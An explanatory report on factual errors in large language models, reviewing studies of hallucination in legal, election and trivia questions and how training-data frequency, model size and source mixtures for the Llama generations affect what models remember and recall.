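The first row is a poor measure of legal knowledge because every case in that test was real, so "yes" was always the right answer. Dahl and colleagues also tried invented cases and found that the models tended to say "yes" to those too, which explains some of the low error rates. Llama 2 erred in the opposite direction when the prompt included three examples, getting the question wrong for all 15,000 real cases. With no examples, it was wrong on only 16–30% of them, depending on the court.

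This one question accounts for much of Llama 2's poor overall result. The published rates, averaged with equal weight for each question and court, are about 58% for GPT-4, 69% for GPT-3.5, 70% for PaLM 2 and 86% for Llama 2. Without the question about real cases, the averages are 66%, 79%, 81% and 83%, which still puts Llama 2 last, but only two points behind PaLM 2.

Abstentions can also distort the results. When Dahl and colleagues asked for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, GPT-3.5's hallucination rate was 0% with no examples in the prompt and 100% with three. The model can't have had thousands of quotations memorized in one run and none in the other. Most likely it declined to answer when it had no examples, and the examples led it to make up quotations. Dahl and colleagues describe abstentions as generally rare, but they probably explain the difference on this question.

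The researchers had no ready answer key for the other five kinds of question, such as what legal principle a case established. They asked the model each question twice, with some randomness in its choice of words, and had GPT-4 check whether the answers contradicted each other, which would mean at least one was wrong. When asked for the central holding of 100 Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 contradicted itself 60% of the time and Llama 2 did so 92% of the time.

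These figures are minimums, because a model that repeats the same falsehood passes the test. GPT-4 had a rate of only 8% on what happened after a Supreme Court decision, because it usually answered that the litigation had ended there, although many cases go back to a lower court.

The study is strong evidence that none of the four models could be trusted to recall a randomly chosen federal case, but weaker evidence of how reliable they were in ordinary use. The sample was spread over the years, with Supreme Court cases going back to 1794, so it probably contains more obscure cases than a lawyer would ask about. Dahl and colleagues also tested only the 13B version of Llama 2, and the 70B version might have done better.

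### Questions a voter might ask

Voting rules are easy to look up but differ from place to place. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports on a test of five models by the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news site Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The models were GPT-4, Llama 2, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Mistral's Mixtral.

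More than 40 people took part, including state and local election officials, journalists and AI researchers. An Associated Press journalist watched a session at Columbia University, where the group asked questions such as where to find the nearest polling place, according to Fortune (2024). The experts put 26 questions to each of five models and rated the 130 answers for inaccuracy, bias, incompleteness and harm.

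Quartz reported that more than half of the answers contained inaccuracies. When the testers asked about wearing a MAGA hat to vote in Texas, GPT-4 replied that Texas law allowed it, but Texas is one of 21 states that ban campaign clothing at polling places, as Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* points out. Alondra Nelson, one of the project's leaders, told VOA that the problem was often "half truths, partial truths, things that are not quite right".

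Local officials graded the answers, and their knowledge of the rules in their own area is this test's main strength. The main weakness is the small sample of 26 answers per model, which gives a rate near 50% a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the five models. The "more than half" figure also isn't comparable with the biography scores, because an answer with one mistake among several correct statements still counts as inaccurate.

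It is also unclear how well the results apply to the chatbots that voters used. The testers sent their questions through a purpose-built software portal, according to the Bloomberg News story *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows* (2024). A company's consumer app may add instructions or web search, or use a different version of the model.

### Film casts, capitals and supplied facts

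Llama 2 also did worse than GPT-3, an older commercial model, on simpler questions. In *InterrogateLLM*, Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2 for the casts of 3,000 films, the author and publication year of each of 3,000 books, and the capitals of 181 countries. Each prompt included a few solved examples. The table gives the share of answers they counted as hallucinations.

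| Questions | GPT-3 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film casts | 37% | 87% | 72% |
| Books | 38% | 66% | 58% |
| Capitals | 0% | 25% | 60% |

GPT-3 did best on all three sets, but the film figures make every model look less truthful than it was. Yehuda and colleagues graded each cast list by dividing the number of actors who appeared in both the answer and the reference list by the number who appeared in either. They counted anything below 80% as a hallucination. If a film has ten listed actors and a model names seven of them and nobody else, it scores 70%, so its answer counts as a hallucination even though it contains no false statement.

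The 13B Llama 2 model was wrong about capitals more than twice as often as the smaller 7B model. This is odd because the 13B model had more world knowledge in Meta's tests, and it is hard to believe that it knew fewer capitals.

Yehuda and colleagues were testing a way to detect errors by giving a model the answer and having it reconstruct the original question. A correct capital should lead back to the right country. The method separated the 13B model's right and wrong capitals with 96–100% accuracy, which suggests that the answers really were wrong and that the grader had not just rejected an unusual format. The prompt may still have caused the errors, and a single result this strange is weak evidence.

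In *A Comparative Analysis of Conversational Large Language Models in Knowledge-Based Text Generation*, Schneider, Klettner and colleagues (2024) supplied the facts in the prompt, so the models did not need to remember them. Each prompt listed facts in a structured form, such as "Mike Mularkey, coach, Tennessee Titans", and asked for a text that contained only those facts. Two researchers read a sample of the outputs and marked those that invented information, changed numbers or left facts out. With no examples in the prompt, 60% of outputs from LLaMA 1 7B were inaccurate, compared with 41% from Vicuna 7B and 13% from GPT-3.5.

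These figures are not typical error rates, because the hand-checked sample consisted of the 150 outputs with the lowest scores for similarity to human-written texts, half with examples in the prompt and half without. The figures for LLaMA and Vicuna also leave out replies that did not attempt the task, which made up 65% of LLaMA's outputs without examples and 27% of Vicuna's. The 0.60 for LLaMA was therefore calculated from only about a third of its sampled outputs.

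With three examples in the prompt, all of LLaMA's outputs attempted the task, but 61% were inaccurate, so misunderstanding the instructions was not the only problem. After Schneider and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on thousands of examples of this task, 17% of its outputs were inaccurate. A base model could thus misstate facts given in its input, and training on the task removed most of those errors.

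### Judging claims and producing them

*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 open models on 15 tasks and found that they were generally more reliable at recognising true statements than at producing them. This was especially true of the Llama 2 models. They did relatively well on FEVER, where a model decides whether a claim is true, and on a similar set of true and false statements, but poorly on Natural Questions, where a model has to answer Google queries.

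Hong and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that a model's internal activity separates truth from falsehood better than its answers do. Part of the gap has a simpler explanation. A model that guesses between "true" and "false" is right about half the time, while one that guesses a name is almost always wrong. Matching answers against a fixed list also lowers scores on Natural Questions.

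In the court cases, Llama 2 did no better than chance at choosing between "affirm" and "reverse", which suggests that its relative strength at judging claims did not extend to obscure legal facts.

The leaderboard also combines its factual tasks into one average score. Llama 2 7B scored 40.1 and the 13B model 44.5, against 55.4 for Mistral 7B, a slightly later open-weight model. A version of Vicuna built on Llama 2 7B scored 51.4, 11 points above its base model. Fine-tuning on conversations is unlikely to have taught it enough new facts to explain that gain, so the score must partly reflect how a model answers.

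If a model's confidence matched its accuracy, users could ignore its less confident answers. Dahl and colleagues tested this calibration by sampling ten answers to each question and using the share that agreed with the model's most probable answer as its confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2.

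All four models were overconfident. The gap between Llama 2's confidence and its accuracy probably arose partly because it denied that real cases existed and repeated those denials almost every time. A user who asked it the same legal question again would often have received the same wrong answer, and might have taken the repetition as a sign that the answer was right.

### The errors that recur

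The clearest pattern is that models did worse on obscure subjects. ChatGPT's biography score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known, who had fewer than 100 mentions in Wikipedia and fewer than 100 page views. Perplexity AI's score fell by half, even though it had access to a search engine. In the legal study, error rates were lowest for Supreme Court cases and highest for district court cases. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were much more accurate on the most influential tenth of Supreme Court cases than on the rest, but Llama 2 was not.

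The models probably made more errors on obscure subjects because training text mentions them less often, but they did not always do better on prominent ones. They did worst on the appeals court for Washington, D.C., which lawyers generally regard as the most influential. They also did better on Supreme Court cases from the 1950s and 1960s than on the newest ones.

When a model got a name wrong, it often gave a plausible, familiar one instead. Llama 2 credited Joseph Story, a prominent nineteenth-century justice, with far more opinions than he wrote. PaLM 2 did the same with John McLean, who is better known for his dissents.

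Models got dates and numbers wrong in several of the studies. When asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled one of its own decisions, GPT-4 answered incorrectly 73% of the time and Llama 2 98% of the time. Perplexity AI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira had become an American citizen in 2023, but Wikipedia gives 2020. None of these studies compared dates with names of equal obscurity, so they do not prove that numbers are harder for a model to recall. An exact year is also harder to guess than the answer to a question with two options.

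Early models also made errors in references. When Dahl and colleagues asked for the official citation of a Supreme Court case, Llama 2 was wrong 95% of the time and GPT-4 69%. Their grading does not distinguish an invented citation from a real one that belongs to another case, but models did invent cases. In 2023, a court in Manhattan sanctioned a lawyer for filing a brief with fictional citations from ChatGPT. Models that write code make a similar error when they call for software packages that do not exist.

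Citations did not indicate accuracy, even when a search engine supplied them. In Perplexity AI's biographies, 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported sentences had a citation.

Finally, the commercial models often accepted false premises. Dahl and colleagues asked them about dissenting opinions by judges who had not dissented, and about the year the Supreme Court had overruled decisions that still stood. The table shows how often each model answered instead of rejecting the premise.

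| False premise | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Supreme Court justice dissented | 69.1% | 33.8% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| An appeals court judge dissented | 84.2% | 40.8% | 98.3% | 2.1% |
| The Supreme Court overruled the case | 53.1% | 82.1% | 100.0% | 2.7% |

Llama 2 appears to do far better than the other models here, but it often rejected the premise by stating that the case or the judge did not exist. Both were real, so these replies were factual errors, but the grading counted them as successes. A general tendency to deny things would explain both this result and Llama 2's failure to recognise real cases.

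## How the amount of training text affects what a model remembers

Early models made many of their errors on obscure subjects, which training text seldom mentions. Meta trained each new generation on more text, and a larger collection should mention an obscure chemist more often. Experiments suggest that more text reduces these errors up to a point, but that some facts are too rare for moderate amounts of extra text to help much. They also suggest that model size limits how many facts a model can hold.

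### Counting exposures

An exposure is one occurrence of a fact in a model's training text. If a fact appears once in every 100 billion tokens, LLaMA 1 7B, which was trained on 1 trillion tokens, had 10 exposures to it. Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion, had 20, and Llama 3, trained on roughly 15 trillion, had about 150. These figures assume that the mix of sources stays the same. The table extends the calculation to other frequencies.

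| The fact appears once per | 1 trillion tokens | 2 trillion | 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 billion tokens | 100 | 200 | 1,500 |
| 100 billion tokens | 10 | 20 | 150 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 1 | 2 | 15 |

These are averages, and real text is uneven. A minor politician may appear on hundreds of pages during one scandal and hardly anywhere else.

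Adding more text of the same kind also doesn't change the spacing between exposures to a fact. A fact in the third row appears about once every 100 billion tokens, whether training stops after 1 trillion tokens or 15 trillion. The spacing matters because models forget part of what they learn as training continues.

### Learning and forgetting during training

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how a single exposure to a fact affects what a model remembers. They needed facts that no model could have seen, so they had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining from saved copies of the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers had published its training text in order, with the passages mixed into the ordinary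 text.

A third of the passages appeared once, a third appeared ten times in identical wording, and a third appeared ten times in different wordings. Repeated passages appeared 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about 4 million tokens. The researchers tracked the probability OLMo gave to the correct final words of each test sentence. Some test sentences copied the passage, some paraphrased it, and the hardest required combining several of its statements.

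The probability jumped after each exposure and then fell. Repeated exposures raised it over time because each came before the previous gain had worn off. Passages repeated in identical wording produced larger jumps but faster losses than reworded ones, and by the end of the run the two sets had reached about the same level.

Varied wording also helps a model answer questions about what it has memorized. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, cite their earlier finding that a model trained on only one wording of each biography can recite the text but answer almost no questions about it. Ten sentences by different writers are therefore more useful for training than ten copies of one sentence.

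Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. Let *R* be the share of the gain in (log) probability that remains. Between *t*₁ and *t*₂ steps after the peak, *R* falls by about *a* × log₁₀(*t*₂/*t*₁), or about *a* for every tenfold increase in steps since the peak. For the 7B model partway through training, with varied wordings and paraphrased test sentences, *a* was 0.23. At that rate, about 77% of the gain remains after 10 steps, 54% after 100, 31% after 1,000, and none after roughly 90 billion tokens.

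At that rate, a model that sees a fact once per 100 billion tokens would lose everything it gained from one exposure before the next. But this frequency is borderline. Estimates of how many tokens it would take the 7B model to lose the whole gain ranged from about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion, depending on the training stage, wording and test, and 15 of the 18 were above 100 billion. For the 1B model, nearly all the estimates were below 100 billion. All these figures are extrapolations, because the researchers measured forgetting over only about 6 billion tokens.

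Chang and colleagues infer that there is a "learnability threshold". If the gap between exposures is longer than this, the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. This would limit what we can conclude from the table above. Going from 1 trillion to 15 trillion tokens of the same mix would raise a rare fact's exposures from 10 to 150, but the extra exposures wouldn't help if the model lost each gain before the next one. More text would help only with facts that already recur often enough, or if the new text mentioned rare facts at a higher rate than the old. They suggest that larger and more diverse collections do this, but they didn't test it.

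The threshold also depends on how much text the model processes per training step. Cutting that amount to a sixteenth lowered the estimated point of complete loss for the 7B model to between 2 and 9 billion tokens. Meta trained LLaMA 1 with about 4 million tokens per step, as in the main experiment, so that experiment's longer estimates are the relevant ones.

A model apparently does not become a better learner as it trains. An exposure raised the probability by about the same amount after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of earlier training, so more text seems to help by supplying more exposures. Each exposure raised the probability more in the 7B model than in the 1B model. The study measured only probabilities, so it doesn't show how many exposures OLMo would have needed to answer correctly.

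### Common facts and rare ones

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence that how often a fact appears in the training text affects a model's answers. Long-tail facts are those that appear rarely in that text. For each quiz question, the researchers counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born.

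BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. These counts are rough, because in a sample of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. Ten counted documents may therefore include only three or four that answer the question.

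Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. People who answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset with the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest facts.

They also trained a 4.8B-parameter model twice, once on a large web collection and once on the same collection without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The removed documents made up about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full collection, which suggests that the first model had learned the answers from those documents. On rare facts the two models scored about the same, because the first had hardly learned them either.

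BLOOM's figures imply a gain of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. At that rate, doubling the text would add about 3 points, and multiplying it by 15 would add about 12. A 3-point gain is close to what Llama 2 7B and 13B gained in Meta's tests when Meta doubled their training text. The match may be a coincidence, since the BLOOM rate comes from different questions put to one model, and Meta changed more than the amount of text. Kandpal and colleagues expected only small gains from five times as much data.

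They also doubted that adding new sources would help. They compared five collections, including Wikipedia and several large web collections, and found that facts common in one were usually common in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. This suggests that a larger and more diverse collection would not mention rare facts much more densely.

Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so the dataset provides little evidence about rarer facts. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built a harder test, PopQA, from 14,000 facts in the Wikidata database. They measured popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which is easier but less direct than counting documents.

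Larger models did better overall. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, answered 25% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 35%. On the 4,000 least popular subjects the difference was much smaller, with a 6B model scoring 15%, GPT-NeoX 16% and GPT-3 19%. Some of these correct answers were probably guesses. Models can often infer a person's country from the name, for example, and they tended to answer "red" when asked about a colour.

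The two teams disagree about how much model size helps with rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found that it hardly helped, while Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily but slowly with each multiplication of size. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on the rare questions in Natural Questions, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. Both numbers extrapolate far beyond the sizes of the models tested, and are best read as a sign of how slow the improvement was in 2022.

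### Questions checked against a fully known corpus

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text, unlike Llama 2's, is fully public and consists of about 97 million educational web pages. For each of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, they retrieved the 100 most promising pages, searched them for the answer, and had another language model check whether the passage containing it answered the question. They found support for 66% of the questions.

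The 1.9B model answered only 0.8% of questions correctly when no supporting pages were found. Among the other questions, accuracy rose with the number of supporting pages. The larger models were more than twice as accurate on answers found in over 50 pages as on answers found in one to five. The count was capped at 100 pages per question, so it doesn't distinguish between the most common facts, but this shouldn't affect the comparison much.

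The table gives exact-match scores on the supported questions. For the scores in the right-hand column, the prompt included a passage from the training text that contained the answer.

| Model size | Question only | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 561M | 0.3–0.4% | 2.1–2.8% |
| 1.9B | 19.6–19.8% | 46.8–51.6% |
| 2.2B | 23.9–25.0% | 47.9–50.3% |

Even the best of these models missed three-quarters of the questions whose answers were in its training text. Some of those failures were not memory failures, since the model also missed about half of the questions when given the passage containing the answer.

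The smallest model's accuracy did not rise with frequency. Gu and colleagues suggest that it was too small to memorize the facts, but this is hard to judge because the model got fewer than 3% right even when it could copy the answer from the passage. It may have been failing at the task itself, regardless of what it had memorized.

### How much a 7B model can hold

Repeating a fact more often in training would not help if the model had no capacity left to store it. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this limit using biographies of invented people, so that they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and workplace, chosen at random from fixed lists.

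The researchers counted knowledge in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one of 200 birth cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A whole biography contains about 47.6 bits, excluding the person's name. They trained models of different sizes on up to 20 million biographies and used the models' predictions to calculate how many bits each model had stored.

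With 1,000 exposures per fact, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter. These results held for a wide range of model shapes. Models with LLaMA's design matched the others at 1,000 exposures, but at 100 the others stored up to 1.3 times as much, a gap traced to one type of layer in LLaMA's design that takes longer to train.

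For a 7B model, 2 bits per parameter comes to 14 billion bits. That would cover the details of about 290 million such people, if their names took up no space. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, based on a rough word count. At 100 exposures, the capacity falls to 7 billion bits, or about 5.4 billion with LLaMA's design. The largest model in these experiments had about half a billion parameters, so applying the results to LLaMA 7B assumes that the same ratio of bits to parameters holds in a model more than ten times as large.

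In the exposure table, a fact that appears once per 10 billion tokens gets 100 exposures in LLaMA 1 7B's training text, 200 in Llama 2's and 1,500 in Llama 3's. The count therefore rises from the level of the main experiment with fewer exposures to above the level of the one with more. A fact that appears once per 100 billion tokens gets 10 exposures in LLaMA 1 7B's training text and 20 in Llama 2's, fewer than in either main experiment. It passes 100 only with Llama 3.

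Even 150 exposures may be too few in ordinary web text. In another experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens were "junk" about other people, drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared in training. The model could not learn facts it saw so rarely. Compared with training on 100 exposures and no junk, its capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures, 3 with 300, and 1.3 with 1,000. Junk that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity.

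Real web pages contain many one-off details, such as product serial numbers. The experiment suggests that adding more such pages could slow the learning of useful facts, even if the total number of exposures goes up. But the experiment used artificial junk, so the twentyfold loss is not an estimate for Llama's training text.

### Less repetition, more invention

A model that has learned more facts doesn't necessarily make fewer false claims. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when they run out of correct answers. They wrote 95 questions with short lists of answers and asked for more items than existed. One prompt introduced a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five, for the model to complete.

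In this test, copies of the open model Pythia-6.9B saved after 2 to 4 billion tokens of pretraining mostly repeated themselves. Copies saved later repeated themselves less and gave more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones. Saved copies of OLMo showed a similar trend.

Larger models also invented answers more often. When the questions were about made-up people, such as a non-existent manga artist, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. None of the models declined to answer. Chat training also tended to make models invent answers instead of repeating text.

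Requiring 25 items forced many of these errors, so the counts don't measure error rates in normal use. However, Ivgi and colleagues also asked Pythia models for biographies of no required length, and found that larger models made more claims about very obscure people and that a larger share of those claims were wrong. In a separate test, they removed the fixed list length and added examples of abstaining to the prompt, but the models still invented answers.

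Training on more text can shift a model's errors from repeated items to invented ones. This shift is easy to miss in an accuracy score because both kinds of error count equally as wrong. Readers will notice the problem in a list that repeats "blue" nine times, but they can easily mistake a list of plausible false names for fact. Extra training text can therefore make a model more knowledgeable but also more misleading about what it doesn't know.

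### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

So far, a wrong answer has mostly counted as a sign that the model never learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They tested 13 models on each fact in several ways.

To test whether it had stored a fact, a model was given the Wikipedia passage up to just before the answer, then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either task in more than half of its gradable attempts. To show that it could recall the fact, the model had to pass four questions without the passage. Two were in the original direction, such as "Where did Oasis first play?", and two were reversed, such as "Which band first played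 at the Boardwalk?"

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they had to answer immediately. This share fell to 11–12% when they could generate intermediate reasoning ("thinking") first.

The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a fact counted as stored after one success but as recalled only after four. A model that answered each question correctly for 93% of its stored facts, with its misses falling at random, would still fail the recall test on a quarter of them. But the scoring doesn't explain the whole problem, since GPT-5 without thinking passed the direct questions for only 82.9% of the facts it had stored, and the reverse questions for 74%. On multiple-choice versions, the models did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, or better, so they could recognize answers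 they had failed to produce.

A fact's popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the stored facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the unpopular ones. Extra exposures may therefore make a fact easier to recall from an unfamiliar question, even after a model has stored it.

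The study included no Llama models. The nearest comparison is Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family, in which the 1B model failed to store 85% of the facts and the 27B model failed to store 23%. Google also trained the larger Gemma models on more text, so the improvement may not be due to size alone. As storage failures fell, recall failures became more common, reaching 40% without thinking. LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 came in sizes from 7B to 70B and had much less training text than recent models, so missing facts probably caused a larger share of their errors than of GPT-5's, though nobody seems to have measured that share.

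Calderon and colleagues conclude that future gains may depend less on scale than on better recall. That conclusion fits facts with a Wikipedia page, but models may lack many of the rarest facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested more obscure knowledge, such as the research field of a computer scientist with few citations. On the hardest of seven levels, the leading models answered only about 22–28% of questions correctly, and some of those answers were lucky guesses.

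### Why the Llama generations cannot isolate the effect

The ideal experiment would train identical models on different amounts of the same mix of text. Copies of Pythia and OLMo models saved at different points in a single training run come close to this. Meta released only the finished Llama models, which differ in more than token count, so a higher quiz score for a later generation is consistent with the idea that more training text improves recall but doesn't confirm it.

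Li tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At a given size, newer models gained about 0.13 points a month, or roughly 4 points over the whole period, and the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In that time, models of a given size became much better at reasoning, but apparently not much better at recalling facts.

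Li's results do not show that extra training text had stopped helping, because Li did not record how much text each model was trained on. The sample also starts after Llama 2, so it misses the increase from 1 to 2 trillion tokens.

Individual models' scores do not isolate the effect of more training text, because post-training can also change them. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B scored like models 3.5 to 4.2 times their size, which seems to favour more text, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. But Nemotron 70B, which Nvidia made by further post-training Llama 3.1 70B, scored like a model seven times its size. Its pretraining text was the same, so the difference must come from Nvidia's post-training. Llama 4 Scout was trained on more tokens than any other Llama model, including images and video, but scored like a model about a sixth of its size, possibly because it declined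 to answer so often.

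## Which sources the training text came from

The Llama generations also differ in where their training text came from. Meta listed the sources in LLaMA 1's training mixture but disclosed much less about the later mixtures. The choice of sources could affect factual errors because some sources contain more facts per word than others, and some are wrong more often. In experiments on small models, changing the mixture has determined whether a model learned most of a set of facts or almost none.

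### The LLaMA 1 mixture

Touvron and colleagues list seven sources for LLaMA 1. In the table, "share" is the proportion of the training text from each source, and "passes" is the number of times the 33B and 65B models were trained on that source. The token counts are the shares multiplied by the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train those models.

| Source | Share | Tokens (billions) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
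| Common Crawl | 67.0% | 938 | 1.10 |
| C4 | 15.0% | 210 | 1.06 |
| GitHub | 4.5% | 63 | 0.64 |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 63 | 2.45 |
| Books | 4.5% | 63 | 2.23 |
| arXiv | 2.5% | 35 | 1.06 |
| Stack Exchange | 2.0% | 28 | 1.03 |

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and C4, a separately cleaned selection from it, together supplied 82% of the text. The books came from Project Gutenberg, which offers public-domain works, and from a collection called Books3. The code came from GitHub, the scientific papers came from arXiv, and the questions and answers came from the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites.

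Developers choose each source's share of the training text, called its sampling weight, and it need not match the source's size. Wikipedia made up less than 2% of Meta's collection (83 gigabytes of about 4.7 terabytes), but Meta gave it a weight of 4.5%. In a run of 1.4 trillion tokens, that comes to 63 billion tokens. Meta had only about 26 billion distinct tokens of Wikipedia, so the larger models were trained on it 2.45 times. GitHub had the same weight but was four times as large, so about a third of its code went unused.

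Meta used the same sampling weights for the 7B and 13B models, which it trained on 1 trillion tokens. Their training data therefore included 45 billion tokens of Wikipedia, or about 1.75 passes through it.

A model may need hundreds of exposures to store a fact, far more than 2.45 passes over Wikipedia provide. A fact stated in a single Wikipedia article would get two or three exposures from that article, and any others would have to come from other text. Some came from other language editions of Wikipedia, since Meta included 20 editions that overlap in content.

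### Web pages that resemble Wikipedia's references

Meta also used Wikipedia to decide which web pages from Common Crawl to keep. It first removed duplicate lines, non-English pages, and pages that a simple language model scored as low quality. It then trained a classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages, and discarded every page that the classifier did not label as a reference. C4 had been through simpler checks, such as whether a page contained punctuation marks.

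Such a filter probably removes a lot of advertising and spam, but it selects pages that resemble cited ones without checking whether their claims are true. It could keep a fluent article with a false claim and drop an accurate post from a hobby forum. Touvron and colleagues give no scores for a model trained without the filter, so its effect on factual errors is unknown.

### Too few books and papers?

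LLaMA 65B scored 63.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with questions from 57 subjects, many of them academic. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model of similar size, scored 67.5%, and Google's much larger PaLM scored 69.3%. Touvron and colleagues at Meta suggested that LLaMA did worse because it had seen too few books and academic papers. These made up only 177 gigabytes of its training data, while the other developers had used up to 2 terabytes of books.

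A shortage of textbooks in the training text could explain why LLaMA 65B lagged only on exam questions, and some of the evidence fits this explanation. With 64 examples in the prompt, the model beat Chinchilla on both closed-book quizzes, by 39.9% to 35.5% on Natural Questions and 73.0% to 64.6% on TriviaQA, so it did not lack knowledge in general.

The results by subject are less clear. LLaMA trailed PaLM by 15 points in the humanities and only 4 in science and technology, which is roughly what we would expect if a shortage of books were the cause. But it trailed Chinchilla by only 2 points in the humanities, its smallest gap with that model.

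Brief fine-tuning on instructions also raised LLaMA 65B's score to 68.9%, above Chinchilla's. The fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the model what it would have learned from two terabytes of books, so at least part of the earlier gap probably came from how well the model handled the questions.

### Llama 2's "most factual sources"

Touvron and colleagues write that they up-sampled "the most factual sources" for Llama 2 to increase knowledge and "dampen hallucinations". Up-sampling means giving a source more weight than its size warrants, as Meta had done with Wikipedia in LLaMA 1. Touvron and colleagues do not name the Llama 2 sources or give any weights.

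If Meta had reused LLaMA 1's 26 billion tokens of Wikipedia and kept them at 4.5% of the training data, Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens would have included 90 billion tokens of Wikipedia, or about 3.5 passes through the same text. Doubling the share would have meant about 7 passes. The effect on rare facts could be small either way, since repeating identical text helps less in the long term than its immediate effect suggests.

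Meta published no test that isolates the effect of up-sampling. That would require training two models that differ only in their mix of training sources. Meta did run such comparisons for two other design choices, training each model on 150 billion tokens. One compared input lengths of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and the other compared three versions of the attention layers. Meta's analysis of the Llama 2 training text covers its languages, mentions of demographic groups and toxicity, but not its accuracy.

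The input-length comparison does show that factual scores can easily change for other reasons. The model with the longer input scored 1.5 points lower on TriviaQA and the same on Natural Questions. That drop is not negligible, since Llama 2's average gain over LLaMA 1 on the two quizzes was about 3 points at three of the four sizes.

Llama 2 improved more on MMLU, from 35.1% to 45.3% at 7B and from 63.4% to 68.9% at the largest size. Additional books and papers in the training data could explain this, but Meta did not say whether it added any. The larger amount of training text could also explain it. Touvron and colleagues left a similar question open when they found that the 13B and 70B models produced more toxic text than their predecessors. They wrote that the larger amount of data or the different mix might be responsible.

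Up-sampling factual sources makes false pages a smaller share of the training text, but it also leaves those pages in place. Meta removed some sites that contained a lot of personal information but chose not to filter the data further for safety, partly so that the model could be used for tasks such as detecting hate speech.

### Llama 3's filters and mix

Meta disclosed much more about its methods for Llama 3, though it again did not list the sources. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta removed duplicates at three levels: repeated web addresses, near-identical documents, and lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. Removing repeated lines also deleted some frequent, high-quality text, but the Llama Team found that it improved results strongly. It also reduces how often a fact is repeated in identical wording, which helps a model learn the fact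 less than repetition in varied wording does.

Meta then tried several classifiers for quality. One again identified text that Wikipedia might cite. For another, the team described its quality requirements to the chat version of Llama 2 and had it judge whether sample documents met them. They then trained a smaller, faster model on those judgements and used it to score the remaining documents. Meta has not published the requirements, so it is unclear whether they included factual accuracy. If they did, Llama 2 was judging the accuracy of the samples, though it often made factual errors itself.

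Another classifier sorted web pages by the kind of information they contained. Meta used it to reduce the share of subjects that are over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. The training text may therefore have included more about rarer subjects but repeated facts such as film casts less often.

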